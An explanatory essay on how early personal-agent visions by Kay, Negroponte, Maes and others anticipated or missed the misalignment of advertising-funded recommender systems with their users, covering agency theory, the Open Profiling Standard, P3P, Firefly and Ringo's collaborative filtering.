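# How early visions of helpful personal agents anticipated or missed misalignment in recommender systems

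## What was a personal agent supposed to be?

A personal agent is software that learns what one person wants and acts for that person without step-by-step commands. Computer scientists had the idea in the 1950s, and in the 1980s and 1990s designers at Apple, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and elsewhere developed it in essays, films and prototypes. People from the same circle built some of the first recommender systems, which are programs that pick songs, articles or films for each user. Companies later built the large recommenders that order the feeds of social networks and video sites, and they train them mostly to increase the time and attention people give to the service, rather than to do what each user wants. Whether the early designers saw this coming depends a good deal on what they assumed about agents.

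### Kay: from soft robots to cloned goals

Alan Kay, whose group at Xerox PARC had developed much of the modern screen with its windows and icons, gave a short history of the idea in *Computer Software*, a 1984 article for Scientific American. He credited John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, with the idea in the mid-1950s, and Oliver Selfridge with the word "agent" a few years later, when both were at MIT. They envisioned a system that would take a goal from a person, work out the necessary computer operations, and ask for advice in human terms when it got stuck. Kay called it a "soft robot". In this version, the agent does not have to guess what the person wants, because the person states the goal.

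In *User Interface*, an essay published in 1990, Kay (1989) observed that personal computing had so far concentrated on people's dealings with themselves and their tools. He argued that it should now also include other people and agents, "computer processes that act as guide, as coach, and as amanuensis". These roles are rather different, since an amanuensis is a secretary who takes dictation, whereas people hire a coach to push them past what they feel like doing.

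Oren Etzioni and Daniel Weld, who built agents at the University of Washington, quote Kay further in *Intelligent Agents on the Internet* (1995). Kay argued that a better search tool would not be enough, because nobody wants to spend hours looking through hundreds of networks with trillions of items. He called for background processes that can "successfully clone their users' goals and then carry them out", which people would manage instead of handling objects on the screen. Cloning a goal demands much more of an agent than taking an order. An agent that misunderstands an order can at least compare its work with the order, but an agent with a bad copy of the goal will competently pursue the wrong goal.

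In *Manipulation versus management, tools versus agents*, Parry summarises Kay's view that people most need to know how far they can trust an agent, not how powerful it is. The agent must therefore explain itself well enough for them to be confident that it is working for them and is not an escaped genie. Kay also expected agents to spread faster where mistakes are easier to undo. By that test, recommending songs or articles is among the safest tasks to delegate, since a bad pick wastes only a few minutes. But the test applies to mistakes one at a time, and doesn't obviously account for a slight error repeated forty times a day for ten years.

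Another idea in Kay's 1990 essay fits awkwardly with goal cloning. Kay took from the media theorist Marshall McLuhan the view that people shape tools, and that learning to use the tools then reshapes the people. Printing had changed the thought patterns of those who learned to read, and Kay thought the personal computer, if it really was a new medium, would do the same to a whole civilisation. Kay was hopeful about this, and expected the computer to cure the passive boredom of television. But a process can copy a goal only if the goal stays the same for a while. Kay applied McLuhan's idea to the computer as a medium, while the passage on agents treats the user's goals as if they already exist and only need to be copied.

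### An agent on film

Apple had by then shown the public what an agent might look like in *Knowledge Navigator*, a five-minute video from 1987. In it, a professor uses a tablet computer to prepare for a lecture. The agent, a man in a bow tie in a corner of the screen, reads out the professor's messages and appointments, brings up the notes from last semester's lecture, looks for newer articles and tries to reach a colleague, who later helps the professor put together a simulation for the class. Hugh Dubberly, the video's creative director, writes in *Making Knowledge Navigator* (2024) that the tablet arrived with the iPad in 2010, and the agent with Siri in 2011 and ChatGPT in 2022.

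John Sculley, Apple's chief executive, wanted to end his talk at Educom, a trade show for college computing, with a picture of the future. Dubberly Design Office (2007) recalls that the team had about six weeks and some $60,000 to make the video. It did a few days of research, which included William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer*, and had a wooden model of the device within little more than a week. The team shot everything in one day of more than twelve hours because it could not afford a second.

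The agent talks for a reason that has little to do with computing. Without a voice to answer, the professor would have sat in silence "pointing mysteriously at a screen", and the audience could not have followed the story. The team also thought that a conversation with a computer would tell viewers at once that they were watching science fiction. So the most memorable feature of the most famous early agent was a storytelling device. (How much Kay had to do with it is unclear. The 2007 account has Kay giving advice, while Dubberly's 2024 slides say that Kay's ideas were at the core of the video but that Kay became directly involved only with later ones.)

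The film is weak evidence of how anyone at Apple expected an agent to work. Its makers describe it and its half-dozen sequels as marketing material that visualised existing ideas and invented none. The agent can tell which articles the professor has not yet read, but the film does not explain how it got a record of his reading, who else can see that record, or who pays for the service. The film is better evidence that an audience would accept, as an ideal, a discreet helper that works only for its user. Kay said of the series that the main question was "is this the way we want to use technology?" rather than whether the technology was probable.

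### The butler and his newspaper

In *Being Digital* (1995), Nicholas Negroponte, a co-founder of MIT's Media Lab, compares the ideal interface to "a well-trained English butler". The passage is kept in Elon University's database of old predictions. The butler answers the phone, recognises the callers, interrupts only when it is appropriate, and may tell a white lie on the employer's behalf. Such an agent needs to know some field, and to know its user's tastes, inclinations and acquaintances in relation to that field. Negroponte remarks in passing that people who know the butler will have a considerable advantage over strangers, and adds, "That is just fine". It probably is in a private house, but a company with something to sell would want that advantage too.

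The butler's best-known duty was to prepare a personal newspaper. In a 1994 essay for Wired, Negroponte argued that people think they want more information when they really want less. An agent could read every newspaper, catch every broadcast on the planet, and write a personal summary. He guessed that at seven o'clock on a workday, a reader would rather pay The New York Times ten dollars for ten pages than one dollar for a hundred.

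*Being Digital* describes a personalised newspaper called the Daily Me. It would mix the headlines with less important stories about the reader's acquaintances, people they will meet tomorrow, and places they are about to visit or have just left. But Negroponte did not think anyone would want this all the time. On Sunday afternoon the same reader may prefer the Daily Us, with its crossword, advertised bargains, and stories on subjects they never knew would interest them. In the passage that Elon University reproduces, the two papers are opposite ends of one scale, and the reader turns personalisation up or down with a knob like a volume control. A second control shifts the political slant of public affairs coverage between left and right.

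Later critics have often used the Daily Me as shorthand for a reader cut off from everything unfamiliar. This is a little unfair, because the proposal also included the Daily Us and a knob for readers to adjust. Negroponte saw that the same person wants different things on different days. His design requires that readers have this control, notice which mood they are in, and use the control accordingly. It also matters that the reader pays for the selection, because a publisher that earns ten dollars for ten well-chosen pages has no reason to keep anyone reading an eleventh.

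### Maes and the case for delegation

Pattie Maes, also at the Media Lab, built agents that people could use, and needed a more literal definition than "butler". Maes's agent was personalised, proactive, long-lived and adaptive. The last three terms appear on the MIT Media Lab page for the Software Agents Group, along with "semi-autonomous". According to that page, the group wanted software to be an assistant to the user rather than a tool. "Personalised" comes from University of Waterloo lecture notes on Maes's 1997 account.

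A personal agent was supposed to differ from ordinary software by being personalised, proactive, long-lived and adaptive. A personalised agent works from a record of one user's interests, habits and preferences. *Software agents can smooth users' interactions with computers* (MIT News, 1995) reports that Maes called this a "user bot", in contrast to a "task bot", which does chores such as indexing the web for everyone on a network. A proactive agent acts without waiting for a command. A long-lived agent runs continuously, like the refrigerator monitor Maes described in an interview with Edge, which would keep track of the milk and remind its owner when they were driving past the supermarket. An adaptive agent changes its behaviour as it gains experience of its user. Maes said in the same interview that she chose the word "agent" to remind people that they were delegating. A travel agent works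 for the customer and has some idea of the customer's preferences, but may not do the job quite as the customer would.

Not every agent of the period fitted this description. Etzioni and Weld defined an agent as someone who acts on your behalf, and their own prototype, the Internet Softbot, was closer to what McCarthy and Selfridge had wanted. A user could ask it to fetch all of a certain researcher's technical reports that were not already on the user's machine, and the Softbot would plan and execute the commands. They admitted that its ability to adapt to its user was rudimentary, and it rarely ran for more than a few days before it needed a reboot. The Softbot needed a good language for stating goals, whereas Maes's agents needed good evidence of what a person liked. Recommender systems grew out of the work on Maes's kind of agent.

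Maes's 1995 article *Intelligent Software* began with direct manipulation, the kind of interface in which the user must start every task and watch every event. The number of tasks, the amount of information and the number of untrained users were all growing fast, but human attention was not, so Maes concluded that software had to act without waiting for the user. In a remark in Elon University's collection, Maes called agents "the only solution" to the complexity of the online world. The National Research Council's *Agents and Systems Intelligence* (1997), a chapter on giving ordinary citizens access to networks, cited Maes when discussing the case for letting people state goals instead of detailed plans.

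Some people rejected the conclusion, most prominently Ben Shneiderman, who argued for better direct manipulation in the debates published as Shneiderman and Maes (1997). Events have surely borne Maes out on the main point, since nobody now looks through everything online. But the argument from overload shows only that some program must choose on people's behalf, not that it will choose in their interest. An overloaded reader is just as dependent on a filter that serves somebody else's interests. The expectation that the agent would be loyal came from the metaphors of the butler and the travel agent.

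The argument also fits some tasks better than others. Drawing on Kay and Negroponte, Etzioni and Weld concluded that direct manipulation suits tasks people enjoy, and that agents should take over the tedious ones. Recommenders later chose music, films and news, which many people like to browse themselves. In the Edge interview, Maes included new music and the day's news among the things a person should not hand over completely.

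### Some later vocabulary

A recommender system is software that selects and ranks items for each user from a collection too large for the user to look through. An early example is HOMR, a music service from Maes's group that grew out of the Ringo project and led to the company Firefly. A listener filled in a survey, and the program looked for other listeners with similar answers and suggested music based on what those "nearest neighbors" liked.

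Engagement is how much people use a service, measured by clicks, comments, watch time and return visits. Someone might open a video site for one tutorial on mending a tap and leave an hour and nine videos later. That visit adds the same amount to the site's engagement whether the person enjoyed the hour or regrets it.

A considered preference is what a person would choose after reflection, which may differ from what they do in the moment. For example, a man who has resolved to give up late-night snacks may still eat them, and an agent that learned only from his behavior would order more. Maes comes close to this distinction in her 1995 article when she asks whether agents should automate their owners' bad habits or try to teach them better ones, and who would then define "better".

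Misalignment is a gap between what a system pursues and what the people it is meant to serve want or would endorse. Suppose a reader installs a news app to keep up with local politics, but the app's makers have tuned it for clicks. The reader clicks on stories about celebrity divorces, and soon the app shows little else.

The usual illustration is a genie. Schneier on Security's *AIs as Modern Genies* explains the old stories as warnings about the gap between what a person wishes for and what they mean, and Schneier on Security's *Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”* (2026) treats the same problem as one of alignment. Kay had also used the genie comparison. It is not a perfect fit for recommenders, because the reader of the news app never stated a wish. The app's makers did, when they chose clicks as the objective, and they may have got exactly what they intended, so a system can be well aligned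 with its owner while being misaligned with its user.

"Misalignment" came into general use for AI systems only in the 2010s, so Kay, Negroponte and Maes did not use the word in their earlier texts, but they did worry about parts of the problem it names. Rogers's *AI Agents Are Here. How Much Should We Let Them Do?* quotes a 1995 interview in which Maes expected people to ask who is responsible when an agent buys something its owner does not want.

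These visions share five assumptions, each of which could be false even if the others were true. The first is that the agent serves its user. The second is that users' behavior shows what they want, so a program can learn a person's goals by watching. The third is that tastes stay the same or change for reasons unrelated to the agent, which is supposed to follow its user's interests and not change them. The fourth is that nobody else steers the agent, even if the butler's acquaintances may have some advantage. The fifth is that the user can correct the agent, either by turning Negroponte's knob or by disagreeing with the explanation that Kay asked for.

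## Whom was the agent supposed to work for?

The travel agent was one of the comparisons that made a loyal agent seem natural, but in the 1990s travel agents earned much of their income from commissions paid by airlines and hotels. If an airline pays 10% of the fare, an agent earns $40 for booking a customer on a $400 flight and $60 for booking a $600 one. The agent therefore has a reason to recommend the more expensive flight, and the customer hears only about the flights the agent mentions.

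### Agents without interests

Economists call the customer in this example the principal, the person the agent acts for. Agency theory is about what happens when an agent knows things the principal does not and wants something slightly different. Either condition is fairly harmless alone. A customer who could see every fare would notice the cheaper flight, and an agent who earned the same fee for any booking would have no reason to hide it. When both conditions hold, the customer can ring a second agency to compare prices, pay the agent extra to give up the commission, or do nothing and sometimes overpay. The time, the extra payment and the overpayment are all agency costs.

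Crowston and Malone (1988), in *Computational Agents to Support Cooperative Work*, considered what would happen to these costs if the agent were a computer. They worked at MIT's Sloan School of Management and were mainly interested in offices, where managers are the principals and their subordinates are the agents. A manager cannot watch everything, and so has to spend money on supervision or on incentives. Crowston and Malone suggested that computers might reduce these costs because computers "have no inherent interests of their own", so people can make them share their principals' values more precisely. (They added that a perfect match might cost more than it was worth.)

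In their scheme, an agent has goals, which come from the principal, a set of actions, and triggers that start the actions. One working example was the mail sorter in Information Lens, a system that Malone and others had built. Its users wrote rules, such as one that moved any request due today to an urgent folder. Lens agents could also search messages that weren't specifically addressed to the user. The research group received a daily feed of New York Times articles, and a member could have an agent pick out the film reviews or the articles that mentioned computers. This is similar to Negroponte's personal newspaper, except that the reader wrote the rules and could inspect and change them at any time.

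The claim that agents have no interests of their own is convincing for Information Lens, because the person who wrote the rules also received the mail. It is less reassuring for some other agents in the same paper. A buyer's agent would search airline flights for one that suited the buyer. A seller's agent would search credit card purchases and demographic data for likely customers and send them information about the product. The seller could rely on this agent because it, too, had no interests of its own.

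A bargaining rule in the paper shows why it matters who controls the agent. Suppose a seller asks a price *x*, and the most the buyer would pay is a lower price *y*. The buyer's agent could offer 2*y* − *x*, so that splitting the difference gives *y*. If the seller asks $120 and the buyer's limit is $100, the agent offers $80, and splitting the difference gives $100. Crowston and Malone remark that people would have to keep such rules extremely secret, and that some randomness might help too. A seller who knew this rule could find the buyer's limit by averaging the asking price and the agent's first offer, so a buyer whose agent came from the seller would do better to bargain in person.

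They did see that the user and the computer might both be agents of another principal, who could then use the software to control the user. They had employers in mind, and cited Jonathan Grudin's observation that many office systems need a lot of people to use them but benefit only a few. They recommended that the user usually be the principal, because people would accept such agents most easily and the agents would be most effective. They also wanted every agent's principal to be identifiable, just as a vending machine shows whom to call when something goes wrong. Otherwise a bank manager could refuse a loan and blame the computer, when it had only applied a policy that people at the bank had made.

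The guideline seems right, but the prediction behind it is doubtful. People will happily use somebody else's agent if it is convenient. An automatic teller machine works for the bank, yet Crowston and Malone cite it in the same paper as an agent that had gone from a rarity to almost a requirement.

The argument about interests has a larger gap. Software may have no interests of its own, but its owner does, and lower agency costs benefit whoever sets the goals. For example, a bookshop assistant might tell a regular customer that a cheaper paperback will be out next month. This loses the shop money, so for the owner it is an agency cost. The assistant does it because assistants have interests of their own, such as staying on good terms with people they see every week. A program that recommends books for the shop will not mention the paperback unless the owner wants it to. Replacing the assistant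 with software therefore gives the shop an agent that follows its goals more closely, but the customer loses someone who sometimes helped them at the shop's expense.

The owner may still want the program to mention the paperback, because honest advice brings customers back and bad advice might lose them to a rival. This is probably the best defense of the early designers, but it holds only if customers can tell when advice is bad and can easily leave.

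### Who was going to pay?

Apple could make money from an agent simply by selling the computer it ran on. The professor in *Knowledge Navigator*, or the professor's university, would presumably have bought the machine. Apple would then have earned the same amount whether the professor talked to the agent for five minutes a day or five hours. Negroponte's newspaper reader, who also pays directly, is in a similar position.

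But an agent that knows a person well has to keep that knowledge somewhere, and Negroponte worried about this in the same 1994 Wired essay. He thought people were comfortable with an all-knowing agent in their television set, pocket or car, and rightly less comfortable with one out in the network. He pointed out that many butlers and maids have testified against their former employers, in a passage preserved in the Elon/Pew Predictions Database.

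His solution was a third party that would guard people's profiles "like a Swiss bank". He feared that credit card companies were unsuitable because they had sold his name for all sorts of purposes. He suggested a telephone company, perhaps AT&T, or a new venture. According to the extract in the Elon/Pew Predictions Database, the third party would keep its customers' identities confidential while "passing along newsworthy advertising and information".

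Which advertisements reach customers depends on what the profile bank counts as newsworthy, and Negroponte does not say in this passage who pays the bank. If customers pay, it can pass on only the advertisements they would be glad to see, but if advertisers pay, it has a reason to count more advertisements as newsworthy. The comparison with a Swiss bank also fails when a customer loses trust and wants to leave. A Swiss bank no longer has the money once the customer moves it elsewhere, but a company that hands back a profile can keep a copy.

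### Brockman's objection and Maes's reply

In the interview with Edge, John Brockman told Maes that the Media Lab could design agents as research, but corporations that wanted to sell things would build the real ones. Unless people configured their own agents or hired a service that they strictly controlled, he said, their agents would belong to a search engine company, a bookseller or a catalogue company. He predicted that these companies would learn what people wanted and soon be selling their home phone numbers and medical profiles.

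Maes answered that the information an agent has about its user must be "yours and only yours". Brockman asked whether it was naive to expect this. Maes said it was not, because a proposal called the Open Profiling Standard already existed. It came from Netscape, which made a popular web browser, and Firefly, which Maes and her students had founded to commercialise their recommender. Microsoft later joined them.

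Hensley, Metral and three colleagues (1997) submitted *Proposal for an Open Profiling Standard* to the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web. Three of the five worked at Firefly. Under the proposal, a user would enter personal details once, and a program such as the browser would keep them as a profile. To get part of the profile, a website would send a request that identified the site, listed the items requested and stated how the site would use them. The user's program would check the request against the user's permissions and send or withhold the items. If it withheld an item, the site could not tell whether the user had refused or had never filled it in. Sites were also supposed to offer something of value in return and to ask only for relevant information, so a local news service could ask where people live but not what colour their hair is.

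Websites could write to the profile as well as read it, so it would not have been quite "yours and only yours". In one example, a fictional company called Acme Grommets records a customer's favourite grommets in its own section of the profile. Hensley and colleagues give the customer and the company an "equal role" in controlling who may read such a record, and either can block an exchange. Acme could therefore stop the customer from showing the list to a rival dealer. This is unfortunate, because a profile that people could carry from one shop to another would have made it much easier to leave a shop that gave bad advice.

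Companies had commercial reasons to support the standard. The Los Angeles Times' *3 Net Leaders to Propose Privacy Standard* (1997) reported that sites would be able to track the demographics of their visitors and tailor information to them. In a joint announcement that Microsoft (1997) published on 11 June, the partners said that more than 100 companies had backed the standard in less than two weeks. The latest to join included the advertising agencies Fallon McElligott and Kirshenbaum Bond and Partners. The partners promised businesses "increased advertising and commerce revenue" from a deeper understanding of their customers. The privacy safeguards could still be real, and some people would surely rather see advertisements based on details they had agreed to share.

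Maes's reply met only half of Brockman's objection. Brockman had asked who would own the agents and what the owners would do with people's information. The Open Profiling Standard addressed the second question. A bookseller that learned a customer's tastes with full consent could still recommend whichever books it most wanted to sell.

### What became of the standard

The W3C never adopted the Open Profiling Standard as a separate standard. By July 1997 it had become one contribution to a larger W3C project (Microsoft, 1997), which was soon called the Platform for Privacy Preferences, or P3P. The Open Profiling Standard "quickly shriveled up", according to Praxagora's *Promises, Promises, Promises*.

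P3P began as something even closer to a personal agent. Cranor (2002), in *The Role of Privacy Advocates and Data Protection Authorities*, recalls that many participants imagined browsers haggling with websites over privacy through offers and counter-offers. The working groups reduced this to a single round in which the site made all its offers at the start, and later removed negotiation altogether. They also removed the mechanism for transferring a user's data, two years after the W3C's management had decided to include it. This mechanism was the part of P3P most like the Open Profiling Standard. Some members had never liked having a privacy tool that made it easier to hand over data.

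Cranor (2012) writes in *Necessary But Not Sufficient* that negotiation was dropped mainly because it was complicated to implement and industry was not interested, but also because of a worry that it would not benefit consumers. Cranor and Paul Resnick had found in a theoretical analysis that negotiation would probably encourage websites to adopt strategies that did nothing for their visitors' privacy. This is a serious problem for the idea of bargaining agents, because even a perfectly loyal agent can get a poor deal from a stronger party.

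P3P was reduced to a format for privacy policies that a browser could read. From 2001, Microsoft's Internet Explorer could compare a site's policy with the user's settings and block its cookies, the small files that let a site recognise a returning visitor. Thousands of websites got round this with bogus policies. In a later blog post, Cranor gives the example of Google, whose policy consisted of the words "This is not a P3P policy!" and a link to more information. Internet Explorer could not parse the sentence, treated it as an acceptable policy and let the cookies through. Cranor knew of no regulator that had announced an investigation.

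The working group closed in 2006 because too few companies took part. The W3C retired the group's last specification, *The Platform for Privacy Preferences 1.1 (P3P1.1) Specification* (Cranor, Dobbs and colleagues, 2006), in 2018. In agency theory's terms, the browser may have worked for the user, but it could not monitor the websites, because it could read a site's promise but not check whether the site kept it.

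### Firefly changes hands

Firefly had meanwhile become a good test of whether a loyal agent could cover its costs. It opened its website in October 1995 and added profile pages, messages and groups to the recommendations so that people with the same obscure tastes could find each other. Maes recalls in *Intelligent Agent*, Steven Johnson's profile of her career, that the site led to a number of marriages.

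Firefly had started out as Agents Inc. ADTmag's *Agents are abuzz these days* quotes its stated mission, which was to provide "personalized, unbiased product recommendations in the electronic marketplace". But the company needed an income, and much of the interest came from people with products to sell. BusinessWeek reported that marketers saw Firefly's agents as a step towards their "Holy Grail", a way to predict what customers would want next and reach them with a personal pitch, for perhaps a tenth of the cost of traditional direct marketing. Firefly licensed its software to Yahoo, Rolling Stone and the bookseller Barnes and Noble. Brockman had named a bookselling company among the owners to be wary of.

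By 1998, academics who studied electronic commerce were describing the technology from the seller's side. In *Recommendation Systems*, Stohr and Viswanathan (1998) present Firefly as an example of one-to-one marketing, in which a firm learns the needs of each customer. They write that a firm can use such a system as "a marketing tool to positively influence consumer perceptions and preferences". They also write that the owners' self-interest could bias a system's recommendations, and that people's trust would depend partly on whether the recommendations were unbiased. Like Maes, they also offer the technology as a cure for overload, so evidently the same program could be described both as an aid to the user and as a marketing tool for the seller.

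The business did not do well. In April 1998 Microsoft (1998) announced it would buy Firefly, which it described as a leader in privacy technology, and said the purchase would help it build products that met the P3P protocols. Internet News' *Microsoft to Acquire Firefly* (1998) reported a price under $40 million. ADTmag thought Microsoft had wanted the tools for exchanging private information rather than the recommender. Microsoft announced it would shut the website on 18 August 1999, when few people still used it. Tech Monitor reported that the technology and the engineers had gone into Passport, Microsoft's system for signing in to many websites with one account. Directions on Microsoft's *Passport Role Scaled Back* (2004) reported that Passport had also "all but disappeared" from the company's public presentations by 2004.

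One failed company is weak evidence that loyal agents cannot survive. Johnson blames Firefly's failure largely on timing, because the kind of advertising that later supported Facebook and Twitter did not yet exist. But if that is right, it is discouraging for Firefly's original mission, because the income it lacked would have come from advertisers, whom the company would have had to please as well as its users.

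Looking back, Maes told Johnson that her group had modelled people and collected data about them because it thought it could help people by knowing more about them. "We were a little bit naive I guess", she said, about how all this would be used in the long run. Brockman had also used the word "naive". The mistake was to expect that whoever knew a person's tastes would use that knowledge on the person's behalf. Maes was not naive about privacy, on which Firefly worked harder than most companies of the time.

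### Shops and search engines

The people who built recommenders for shops were quite open that these systems worked for the shops. *Recommender Systems in E-Commerce* (Schafer, Konstan and Riedl, 1999) explains how recommenders help websites increase their sales by turning people who are only browsing into buyers, persuading buyers to add more to their orders, and making customers loyal. Konstan and Riedl had an interest in the subject, since they had co-founded Net Perceptions, which sold recommenders to shops. They had also built one of the first recommenders as university researchers, so they knew the technology before shops began buying it.

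Schafer and colleagues call the recommenders of 1999 mainly "buy-side" systems, which work on behalf of the customer in deciding what to buy. A system on the seller's side, they write, could estimate how sensitive each customer was to price and charge accordingly, so that the shop made ten cents' profit from one customer and a dollar from another on the same product. They say that this raises difficult ethical issues. The technology would need little change, however, because the purchase records a shop uses to predict what someone would like are also evidence of what that person would pay.

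Schafer and colleagues suggest that the best recommender for customers may be one that needs no effort and stores nothing about them between visits, because it leaves them free to shop elsewhere. For the shop, the best recommender stores information about customers and asks them for some work, such as rating books, because people who have spent hours teaching one shop their tastes will not want to start again with another. The researchers call this "stickiness" and predict that most recommenders will have it, since shops will run most of them.

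This is a problem for Maes's definition of an agent. She wanted agents to be long-lived and to adapt to their users. Both qualities are plainly good in an agent that belongs to the user, but in a shop's agent they make the customer more expensive for the shop to lose and less able to leave. That also weakens the reply that competition will stop an agent from acting against the customer. A rival may be only a click away, but it lacks what the first shop has learned about the customer, and Schafer and colleagues note that sites own the information they collect and have little reason to share it with competitors. They expected the relationship between site and customer to benefit the customer often, "but not always".

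Competition also requires that people can recognise bad advice, and two graduate students at Stanford doubted that they could. *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine* (Brin and Page, 1998) described a prototype called Google and included an appendix on advertising, then the main business model for commercial search engines. One of the prototype's top results for "cellular phone" was a study of how phones distract drivers. Brin and Page wrote that this result would be hard to justify to advertisers if a search engine took money for phone advertisements. They expected search engines funded by advertising to be "inherently biased towards the advertisers and away from the needs of the consumers".

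Some of the bias Brin and Page described was easy to see. A search engine called OpenText had reportedly sold places at the top of its results. An uproar followed, and OpenText did not survive. They worried more about subtle bias. A search engine could slightly raise the scores of friendly companies and slightly lower those of their competitors, and users would be very unlikely to notice, since even experts find it hard to evaluate search results. They had also found that one major search engine did not return a large airline's homepage when someone searched for the airline by name. The airline had bought an expensive advertisement linked to that search, which it might not have needed if the search engine had worked properly.

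The airline case is more interesting because it can happen without anyone favouring an advertiser. The search engine earns money from ads when its results fail to show people what they are looking for, so it has less reason to improve those results. Brin and Page concluded that there should be a competitive, transparent search engine in academia. Google instead became a company and one of the world's largest sellers of advertising. Its history shows that a founder's clear warning gives little protection when advertising is the easiest way to pay for a free service, though it does not show that Google biased its results in the way they feared.

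The largest feeds now depend on advertising. In 2024 it brought in about 98 percent of revenue at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, and about three quarters at Alphabet, which owns Google and YouTube. Users seldom pay for these services, so they are not principals in the sense that Crowston and Malone recommended. They still matter, because advertisers will not pay for a feed that nobody reads.

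Feeds create a slightly different conflict of interest from search. Someone searching for a phone wants to find it and leave, and a biased search engine sends them to the wrong shop. People often open a feed with nothing particular in mind, and the company can show them an advertisement every few posts for as long as they keep scrolling. Even if it favors no advertiser, it can still earn more when people stay longer than they meant to.

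## How was the agent supposed to learn what its user wanted?

Even a loyal agent has to find out what its user wants. Users can tell it, as the users of Information Lens did when they wrote rules for sorting their mail. Maes thought this was too much work for most people, who would have to notice that a rule might help, write it in an abstract language and revise it whenever their work changed. Programmers could supply the knowledge instead, but then everyone would get the same agent, with the same programmers' mistakes. Maes preferred an agent that started with almost no knowledge and learned from its user.

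The best-known account of how an agent could learn what its user wanted is Maes's 1994 article *Agents that Reduce Work and Information Overload*, whose abstract is in the Elon/Pew Predictions Database. *Agents*, Brandeis University's lecture notes on the article, lists four ways the agent could learn: by watching the user, taking praise and complaints, following explicit instructions, or asking other people's agents for advice.

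### The mail clerk

In *Learning Interface Agents* (1993), Maes and Kozierok describe the mechanism in more detail. They built one agent that handled email and another that scheduled meetings. The method requires that people do a lot of repetitive things with the software and that different people do them differently. Without repetition, the agent has no pattern to learn, and if everyone has the same habits, a programmer might as well build them into the software.

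Each time the user does something with a message, the mail agent stores the situation and the action as a pair. It describes the situation by features that the programmers chose beforehand, such as the sender, the words in the subject line and whether the user has replied. When a new message arrives, the agent calculates how far it is from every stored situation, giving some features more weight than others. If one sender's messages have nearly always ended up in the same folder, for example, the sender gets a large weight. The agent then takes the closest few situations, say five, and predicts the action with the most support among them, counting closer situations more heavily.

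It also works out how confident it should be:

confidence = (1 − (*d*₁/*n*₁) ÷ (*d*₂/*n*₂)) × *m*/*N*

Here *N* is the number of situations the agent consults, and *m* is how many of them are close enough to count. Of those *m* situations, *n*₁ support the predicted action and *n*₂ support something else, while *d*₁ and *d*₂ are the distances to the nearest situation of each kind. Suppose a message arrives from a music mailing list. Among the five closest messages, the user filed four in a music folder, the nearest at a distance of 0.2, and deleted one, at a distance of 0.8. The confidence in filing is (1 − 0.05/0.8) × 5/5, or about 0.94. If only two messages were close enough to count, one filed at 0.2 and one deleted at 0.8, the confidence would be (1 − 0.25) × 2/5, or 0.30.

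The user sets two thresholds that determine what the agent does next. Above the lower one, called "tell-me", the agent suggests the action. Above the higher one, called "do-it", it acts without asking and lists the action in a report the user can read later. With thresholds of 0.2 and 0.8, the agent would file the message in the first case and only suggest filing it in the second. Each action has its own thresholds, so a careful user can let the agent file messages on fairly slight evidence but make it ask before deleting any. This applies Kay's view that people will delegate more readily where they can undo mistakes.

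The agent keeps every example instead of reducing them to rules, so it can explain a suggestion by showing similar messages and what the user did with them. Maes and Kozierok hoped people would come to trust it gradually, as they might a new assistant. They took seriously Shneiderman's objection that an agent that was sophisticated from the start would make people feel they had lost control.

Maes and Kozierok tested seven scheduling agents on several months' worth of meeting problems. All seven came to predict mostly correctly, with high confidence in most of their right predictions and low confidence in almost all of their wrong ones. But the users were simulated, and they expected real people to be less consistent. *Collaborative Interface Agents* (Lashkari, Metral and Maes, 1994) used the real mail of two graduate students, about a hundred messages each. The newcomer's agent needed about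 40 examples before it could make suggestions consistently, even with its tell-me threshold, the confidence required to offer a suggestion, set at only 0.1. When it could consult the other student's experienced agent, it made accurate predictions with high confidence from the start. That is encouraging but not very surprising, since the two students belonged to the same research group and filed messages from the same music list in the same way.

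In all of these tests, a prediction is correct if it matches what the user did. For a user who never opens letters from the tax office until the final reminder, an agent that learned to put those letters at the bottom of the pile would get a perfect score.

### Ringo

An agent that watches someone sort mail can learn how that person handles familiar kinds of message, but it can't recommend a band the person has never heard of. Programs of the time also couldn't judge from a recording whether the music was any good. Ringo, the forerunner of HOMR and Firefly, based its recommendations on other listeners' opinions. Shardanand and Maes (1995) describe this in *Social Information Filtering* as automated word of mouth. It became known as collaborative filtering, which means recommending to one person what people with similar past ratings or behaviour liked.

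Ringo opened to the public on 1 July 1994 and worked mostly by email. A new user received a list of 125 artists, some of them the most frequently rated and the rest picked at random, and scored the ones they knew from 1 ("Pass the earplugs") to 7 ("BOOM! One of my FAVORITE few!"), with 4 meaning indifference. Users were told to rate artists by how much they liked listening to them, not by skill or originality. These scores are explicit ratings, judgements that users give on purpose.

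To compare two listeners, Ringo took the artists or albums that both had rated and calculated a correlation around the midpoint of the scale:

*r* = Σ(*a* − 4)(*b* − 4) ÷ √(Σ(*a* − 4)² × Σ(*b* − 4)²)

where *a* and *b* are the two listeners' ratings of the same item. Suppose Ann rates three albums 7, 2 and 6, Ben rates them 6, 1 and 7, and Cal rates them 2, 6 and 1. Subtracting 4 gives 3, −2 and 2 for Ann, 2, −3 and 3 for Ben, and −2, 2 and −3 for Cal. The products for Ann and Ben are 6, 6 and 6, which add up to 18, and dividing by √(17 × 22) gives about 0.93. The products for Ann and Cal add up to −16, and dividing by √(17 × 17) gives about −0.94.

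Ringo then dropped everyone whose correlation with Ann fell below a cut-off. A cut-off of 0.6 would leave Ben but not Cal, so if Ben gave a fourth album 6, Ringo would predict that Ann would give it 6 too. When several people passed the cut-off, the prediction was the average of their ratings, weighted by their correlations with Ann. If Dee, whose correlation with Ann is 0.70, gave the same album 4, the prediction would fall to (0.93 × 6 + 0.70 × 4) ÷ (0.93 + 0.70), or about 5.1.

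The midpoint matters because some people rate only music they like. Pearson's *r*, the usual correlation coefficient, compares each rating with that person's own average. If one listener gives three albums 7, 6 and 7 and another gives them 6, 7 and 6, Pearson's *r* is −1, as though the two had opposite tastes. If the ratings are measured from the midpoint of 4 instead, the correlation is 0.93, which fits two people who love all three albums much better.

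Shardanand and Maes tested several methods of predicting ratings on the profiles of 1,000 users, who had rated 1,876 artists between them. They hid a random fifth of each person's ratings, predicted them from the rest, and measured the errors. As a baseline, they used each artist's average rating as the prediction for every user. They also measured errors separately for extreme ratings (1, 2, 6 and 7), since people mainly want to hear about music they would love or hate.

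| Method | Average error, all ratings | Average error, extreme ratings | Share of ratings it could predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artist's average score | 1.3 | 1.8 | 90% |
| Pearson's *r*, no cut-off | 1.1 | 1.5 | 99% |
| Correlation around 4, cut-off 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 91% |
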